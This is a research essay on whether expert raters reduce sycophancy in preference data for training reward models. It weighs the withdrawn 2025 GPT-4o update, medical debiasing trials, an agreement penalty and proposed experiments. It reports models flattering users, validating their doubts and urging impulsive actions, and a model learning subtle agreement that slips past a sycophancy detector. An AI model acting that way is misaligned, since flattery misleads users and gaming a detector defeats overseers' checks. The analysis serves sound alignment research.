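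The scores don't show why the original raters made their choices. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that accept the false claim about amoxicillin. The raters may have believed the claim or sided with users who believed it. They may also have rewarded agreement with many true claims, and the reward model then learned to favour agreement in general. The raters may even have done nothing wrong. The reward model may be unable to identify the correction as true, or the agreeing answers may simply be better written, since the language model wrote them under different instructions.

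Scoring the same answers after a neutral question would show whether the user's suggestion affects the scores. In an invented example, the false answers score 0.2 higher than the true ones after the suggestion. If they also score 0.2 higher after the neutral question, the suggestion made no difference, and the reward model has a fixed preference for the false claim. If they instead score 0.3 lower, the suggestion moved the gap by 0.5. Even then, a developer would not know whether the raters were being kind to users or favouring their own beliefs when judging answers to their own prompts.

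### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, against favourable feedback from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

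Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off" before the release. The technology journalist Franzen reports that OpenAI overrode this small group's concerns because a broader group of general users had given positive feedback. The company later accepted that it should not always judge a model by quantitative data alone.

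OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI uses signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to train its models. A user who presses one is judging an answer to her own message, so these signals are author-coupled labels. The case is consistent with the conjecture that such labels encourage sycophancy, but OpenAI did not compare them with other people's judgments of the same answers.

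Positive user feedback was also weak evidence against the testers' concern. Users would probably approve of a more helpful update, but they might approve just as much of a more flattering one, so one could hardly distinguish the two even with a great many favourable responses. The testers' vague impression could therefore be more informative than a much larger amount of user data.

The case's implications for domain experts are less clear. Franzen describes the people whose judgement OpenAI came to value as trained power users. Their expertise was in how the model normally behaves, so they might notice a change in its manner and still miss a false claim about a drug. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had also told its testers to concentrate on tone and style, and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

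Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was. Its value depends on how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out well. If they thought half of all updates were slightly off, OpenAI had some reason to discount the warning. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the company's longer explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage, but the explanation covers only one failure.

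### What direct evidence about experts would require

None of these studies compares domain experts with crowdworkers. Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. both inferred the user's beliefs from the prompt rather than using a separate record of the raters' beliefs. The results therefore can't show whether experts reward undeserved agreement less than crowdworkers do, or whether any improvement comes from experts' knowledge or from a weaker preference for answers that match their own beliefs.

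MultiPref could help answer the first of these questions, because two graduates and two crowdworkers rated each pair. In about 15 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, exactly one answer agreed inappropriately. If the same were true of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, about 1,600 would be useful, with more than 3,000 judgements from each group. A study would need only about 600 independent judgements per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 58 to 50 per cent in how often raters chose the answer that agreed inappropriately. The real number of useful pairs may be much lower, because MultiPref's users may make fewer claims. Raters with degrees also may not have practised professionally.

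To find out why the groups differed, researchers would need to record each rater's belief before she saw the prompt. They would also need prompts in which the user is right as well as prompts in which she is wrong. In the notation of the earlier worked example, where t is the weight of the truth, k is siding with the user and s is self-agreement, the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer would be:

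| | Rater shares the user's belief | Rater holds the opposite belief |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | −t + k + s | −t + k − s |
| User is right | t + k + s | t + k − s |

Half the difference between the columns gives s, half the difference between the rows gives t, and the average of all four cells gives k. Researchers could calculate these values separately for pharmacists and crowdworkers. If pharmacists had a smaller s, their training might have made them fairer to answers that contradict their beliefs. If s were the same in both groups, pharmacists would give better labels only where more of them held the correct belief.

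This calculation alone can't isolate agreement bias, because s also includes a rater's honest preference for what she believes to be true. The researchers would also need the test described earlier, in which the same flaw appears in answers on both sides.

The method also assumes that raters have settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the ratings that the same people gave to identical or very similar material in two datasets. The ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers accept that people may be more consistent when they compare two concrete answers, especially if one is clearly better.

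PluriHarms includes its raters' ideology, but this and other personal characteristics explained little or none of the variation in how consistent the raters were. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether ideology affected which answers raters favoured. Even so, general political outlook would be a poor proxy for an expert's beliefs about a specific professional question, such as a pharmacist's beliefs about amoxicillin.

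Discarding inconsistent raters can change the verdict as well as reduce the noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of that difference may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A study of experts could instead show each rater some of the questions and pairs twice, and compare the changes in their answers with the differences between experts and crowdworkers.

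## Trials of procedures meant to reduce the biases

Most raters for these datasets simply read the answers and chose one. A developer who hires experts can also change how they judge, for instance by asking for their own view before showing them the prompt. Martínez and Martínez argue that anchoring and confirmation bias need different remedies. A delay or a second reference point may be enough to weaken an anchor, whereas confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured belief. Most of the trials below come from medicine and measured whether doctors reached the right diagnosis, which is only indirect evidence of how fairly experts would rate other people's answers.

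### Recording a judgement first

An expert who writes down her own view before reading a premise can compare the two, which should protect her mainly against anchoring. But committing to a view may also strengthen self-agreement. Similarly, delayed and selective advice in Kokje's face-matching task led people to ignore correct suggestions more often.

Suppose that in the earlier worked example, reading the premise first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the answer that agrees with the user. Recording a view beforehand cuts this to 0.1 but raises self-agreement, s, from 1.5 to 2.0. These numbers are invented. A pharmacist would then choose the agreeing answer this often:

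| Pharmacist's belief and user's premise | Reads the premise first | Records her view first |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist right, user wrong | 20% | 9% |
| Pharmacist wrong, user wrong | 83% | 85% |
| Pharmacist wrong, user right | 55% | 33% |

The procedure helps pharmacists who know the current guidance. It doesn't help those who still believe the old rule when the user makes the same mistake, and it makes them more likely to reject a user who is right.

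Recording a rater's view takes only one extra question per prompt. A developer who mainly wants to know what raters believe could instead ask them some weeks earlier, among many unrelated questions. Raters would probably feel less committed to those answers by the time they rated anything, though the premise could still influence them.

### Structured reflection

"Consider the opposite" is an instruction to think of reasons why one's first judgement might be wrong. Deliberate reflection is a more detailed version for doctors, which Mamede and Schmidt describe in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were correct but does not see. She does the same for an alternative diagnosis, then ranks the diagnoses by likelihood. A rater could treat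 the user's premise in the same way. For example, if amoxicillin weakened the pill, women taking both should have lower hormone levels, so she could ask whether any study had found that.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede's team tested reflective reasoning on 36 medical residents in Rotterdam. Availability bias means overestimating the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The residents first evaluated diagnoses for six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled the earlier cases but had different causes. Finally, they returned to those four and reflected on them.

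| Average score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Quick diagnosis, unrelated cases | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Quick diagnosis, misleadingly similar cases | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| After reflection, misleadingly similar cases | 2.31 | 2.03 |

Only the more experienced residents did worse on the misleading cases, and reflection restored most of their lost accuracy. But all the residents reflected, so the experiment can't show whether the specific steps helped or whether any second look would have worked as well. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge a later experiment in which going through a case again improved diagnoses as much as deliberate reflection did.

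The bias has also been hard to reproduce. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and six hours later scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling that disease and 0.70 on comparable cases. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection restored their accuracy. However, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a later experiment at several centres, produced too few biased errors to replicate the 2010 result.

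Two reviews found modest benefits overall. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, put the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covered a wider range of tools and found an effect of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen doctor using a tool would outscore one without a tool about 61 per cent of the time on the first estimate and 56 per cent on the second.

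Reflection helps only when the doctor has relevant knowledge to draw on. In one experiment that Mamede and Schmidt review, it raised residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35 per cent and made no difference on simple ones. Medical students improved on the simple cases but did worse on the complex ones. Reflection might therefore work better for pharmacists than for crowdworkers, who could reason themselves into a mistake. Their review draws mostly on Mamede and Schmidt's own research, though, and all the studies used written cases that contained the information needed for diagnosis.

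In the largest single test that Mamede and Schmidt describe, Ilgen and colleagues asked almost 400 clinicians to list the three most likely diagnoses, then the features that did and didn't fit each, and found no benefit. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this reversed the proper order, because doctors should think of new diagnoses as they examine the evidence against their first one. If they are right, the method may suit preference labelling poorly, because a rater sees two rival answers from the start, which is closer to Ilgen's procedure.

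Brief advice to think carefully seems to achieve little. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a tool meant to make medical professionals slow down on cases designed to induce bias. *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that the tool made no difference to their accuracy. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants, found that instructions to try to disprove one's own belief did not make ratings of an innocent suspect's guilt more accurate.

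Training doesn't necessarily carry over to later work either. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied the deliberate reflection procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, without a prompt to use it, they diagnosed new cases no more accurately than a control group. They may already have been reflecting without being told to. Even so, a developer who wants raters to reflect would be safer building the steps into the rating form than teaching them once.

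Considering the opposite also has a limitation specific to preference data. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, it may work by making people settle on a point midway between two possibilities. If the exercise lowers the share of a panel choosing the false answer about amoxicillin from 80 to 65 per cent, the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62, but the false answer still wins. On a well-informed panel, the exercise would shrink the true answer's lead.

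Reflection also takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by two physicians who objected that Mamede's team had ignored this, and that doctors only have time to reflect selectively. Raters would face the same problem, since they would have no reason to stop and reflect on a false premise that looks obviously true.

Considering both sides can also help lay raters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that showing them arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

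### Refreshing the relevant knowledge

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to prevent bias by improving doctors' knowledge instead of their reasoning. They randomly assigned 91 Brazilian residents to a two-hour exercise on either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. The residents listed the findings that distinguish the diseases and compared their lists with experts' answers. A week later, the researchers showed them a case of hepatitis or of inflammatory bowel disease, then tested them on similar-looking cases with other causes.

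Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on cases where the researchers had tried to mislead them, while the other residents scored 0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference 0.05 to 0.27). Those who had studied the diseases also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often. On the remaining cases they scored 0.36 and the others scored 0.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

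This result supports the idea that expertise can reduce a bias, not only correct ignorance. However, the knowledge has to be specific, so a panel would need a separate exercise for each group of easily confused questions. For example, pharmacists might work through how rifampicin differs from amoxicillin before rating prompts about contraception. An outdated answer key would make the whole panel's labels worse, because the exercise would teach every rater the same errors.

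### Hiding the conclusion

Some journals accept or reject a study on its design before anyone has collected the data, so an unwelcome result can't lower reviewers' ratings of the method. In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers who saw no results rated the method lower than those who saw welcome results and higher than those who saw unwelcome results.

Hiding a study's result doesn't help when evaluators can already tell from the topic which side the study might support, as the ethics boards that Clark and colleagues describe could.

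Hiding the conclusion of a chatbot's answer is harder, because the conclusion is often most of the answer. A developer could remove the recommended treatment from two answers about prostate cancer and ask a urologist which one explains the risks better, but the urologist might recognise surgery from its side effects alone. Somebody also has to edit every answer, and the rater must eventually see the conclusion, because a well-explained recommendation can still be wrong. At most, a developer can lock the first rating before the rater sees the rest.

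### Detailed rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall choice with a list of criteria. It can stop a rater from overlooking a missing safety warning in an answer she likes. If the rubric also fixes how many points the warning is worth, she can't excuse the omission once she has noticed it.

Vague criteria leave more room for bias. In Goldberg and colleagues' study, NeurIPS authors favoured reviews that recommended acceptance, even when they rated understanding and evidence separately. Mamede and Schmidt report that checklists about reasoning have had little effect on diagnosis, while checklists about the content of a case appear to help. A specific question such as "Does the answer say that vomiting can make the pill less effective?" should therefore work better than "Is the answer accurate?" or a reminder to avoid bias.

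Even a specific checklist may not be enough, since the Greek teachers had one showing which answers were right and still stayed close to the suggested mark. Rubrics also take experts a long time to write, and whoever writes them decides what matters, as with a rule about disclaimers for the psychiatrists.

### Panels with opposed views

A developer could recruit equal numbers of raters from each side of a dispute. Each rater would be as biased as before, but their self-agreement would pull in opposite directions. With the original values in the worked example (t = 0.8 and k = 0.4), the reward advantage of the answer that accepts the false premise would be:

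| Panel | s = 0 | s = 1.5 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% share the error | −0.40 | −1.44 | −1.85 |
| 50% share the error | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.11 |

Dividing a panel evenly brings the result closer to what raters without self-agreement would give. But the stronger the raters' self-agreement, the closer the reward comes to a tie, because convinced raters on both sides pay little attention to the evidence. Balancing the panel doesn't reduce the bias toward siding with the user, because raters on both sides share it.

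A panel balanced between opposing views would do harm on a settled question. A developer who recruited pharmacists with outdated beliefs until they made up half the panel would cut the true answer's lead from 1.44 to 0.24. Such panels therefore suit open questions, and the developer has to decide which questions are open. They also require a record of each rater's views on the question, because a job title is an imperfect guide to those views. The prostate cancer survey showed that a panel with equal numbers of urologists and radiation oncologists would still have favoured surgery.

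### Independent labelling and reversed premises

Independent labelling, the remedy based on the author-coupling conjecture, is the simplest of the changes aimed at preference data. It loses information, because an independent labeller may not know what the user wanted or whether the answer solved her problem.

A developer can also use the reversed prompts described earlier to check whether raters side with the user, by showing them the same two answers under both premises. The answers must make sense under both, so neither can begin with "You're right".

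In the earlier example with well-informed pharmacists, the false answer trails by 1.44 in log-odds when the user believes it and by 2.05 when she doesn't. Training on both versions would not remove this difference, because the reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn to adjust to the user's belief. To remove it, the developer would have to combine the votes from both versions and assign the result to each prompt. Averaging the two log-odds would put the false answer about 1.74 behind, whatever the user believed.

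This averaging doesn't reduce self-agreement. If every rater believed the old rule, it would put the false answer 0.70 ahead for all users. The method also doubles the number of judgements and needs either different raters for each version or a long gap between versions. Some differences between the versions are legitimate, since a user who already knows that amoxicillin is safe with the pill doesn't need a long correction.

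### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the raters' choices alone and correcting the reward during training. Their corrected reward is:

corrected reward = reward − λA

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false premise and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making such agreement more common:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

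β is again the strength of optimisation. m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. In the earlier example with one agreeing and one correcting answer and a reward gap of 0.26, λ is 0.26. Training at β = 3 then leaves agreement at 50 per cent instead of raising it to 68. In the example with ten agreeing answers, λ is about 0.30 at β = 1, although the mean reward gap was slightly negative.

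Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model already had. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation at scale and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false premises. That version prevents an increase only on average, so agreement could still rise on some topics.

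The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading the signal from the model's internal activity. They warn that agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their views and an answer can endorse a view through selective framing. The model may then learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

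Suppose the detector in the one-gap example misses a fifth of agreeing answers, all of them subtle. With the same penalty of 0.26 at β = 3, overall agreement rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and subtle agreement rises from 10 to nearly 20 per cent because the model learns to agree in ways the detector misses.

The developer must also know which premises are false, because it should not penalize agreement when the user is right. Pharmacists could help by checking premises instead of choosing between answers. But a pharmacist who still believes the old rule would approve the false premise about amoxicillin and flag the true one, so the developer would end up penalizing answers that agree with well-informed users.

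Shapira and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward, and they describe this part of their work as theoretical. They cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a model kept the best of several answers, which supports the general approach. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder methods do.

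### An experiment on experts and authorship

Researchers could test the effect of hiring experts by comparing domain experts with lay raters under both author-coupled and independent labelling. They would ask pharmacists and lay people many questions about drugs some weeks in advance. Each participant would then write prompts that state one of her beliefs. For every prompt, the researchers would prepare two answers of similar length and tone, one supporting the belief and one opposing it.

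The prompt writers would judge the answers to their own prompts, and other pharmacists and lay people would judge the same pairs. Half of these independent raters would see the premise reversed. Prompt writers can't sincerely judge reversed versions of their own prompts, so the researchers would need writers with opposing beliefs on the same question.

Recording those beliefs is essential because the overall results alone could mislead. In the worked example, 70 per cent of lay raters and 10 per cent of pharmacists share the error. The next table shows how often each group would choose the answer that accepts a false premise.

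| Who judges | Lay people, s = 1.5 | Pharmacists, s = 1.5 | Pharmacists, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | 56% | 19% | 31% |
| The prompt's author | 75% | 75% | 52% |

Pharmacists with less self-agreement look better when they judge their own prompts but worse when they judge other people's, because self-agreement usually favours the truth when the panel is well informed. A study that used only independent raters could therefore mistake the more biased experts for the fairer ones. If the researchers recorded the raters' beliefs, they could estimate s and k separately for each group, as described earlier.

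Researchers could also compare authors with independent raters who hold the same belief. If authorship matters only because authors share the user's belief, the two groups should make similar choices. If authors favour agreement more strongly than the raters do, they probably have a personal stake in being right. Independent labelling would remove that stake even when everyone in a profession shares the same mistake.

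The researchers would also add the same flaw to a randomly chosen answer in each pair, as in the tests proposed earlier. They would then train a reward model and a language model on each group's labels and test both on false premises from ordinary users. Training and testing these models is necessary to check the conjecture's prediction about trained models, since the rest of the experiment tests only the raters.

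### How many comparisons it would take

The necessary size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose raters in one arm choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time and those in another choose it 50 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each arm needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560 comparisons

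The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Four arms would need about 6,240 comparisons in total. Testing whether authorship matters more for experts than for lay people would require about twice as many comparisons per arm, if the two effects differed by five points.

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but one pharmacist's choices tend to resemble one another. If each rater makes m comparisons and any two have a correlation of ρ, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, each arm needs about 3,040 comparisons from about 152 raters. At a correlation of 0.2, it needs nearly 7,500 comparisons from about 375 raters. Recruiting more pharmacists to make fewer comparisons each is therefore more efficient than asking a small panel to make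 many. Having many raters judge the same few pairs causes a similar problem, so the study also needs a wide range of questions.

A much smaller pilot could detect effects as large as those in the worked example. About 95 independent comparisons per arm would be enough to distinguish 75 per cent from 56 per cent, the predicted gap between lay authors and independent lay raters.
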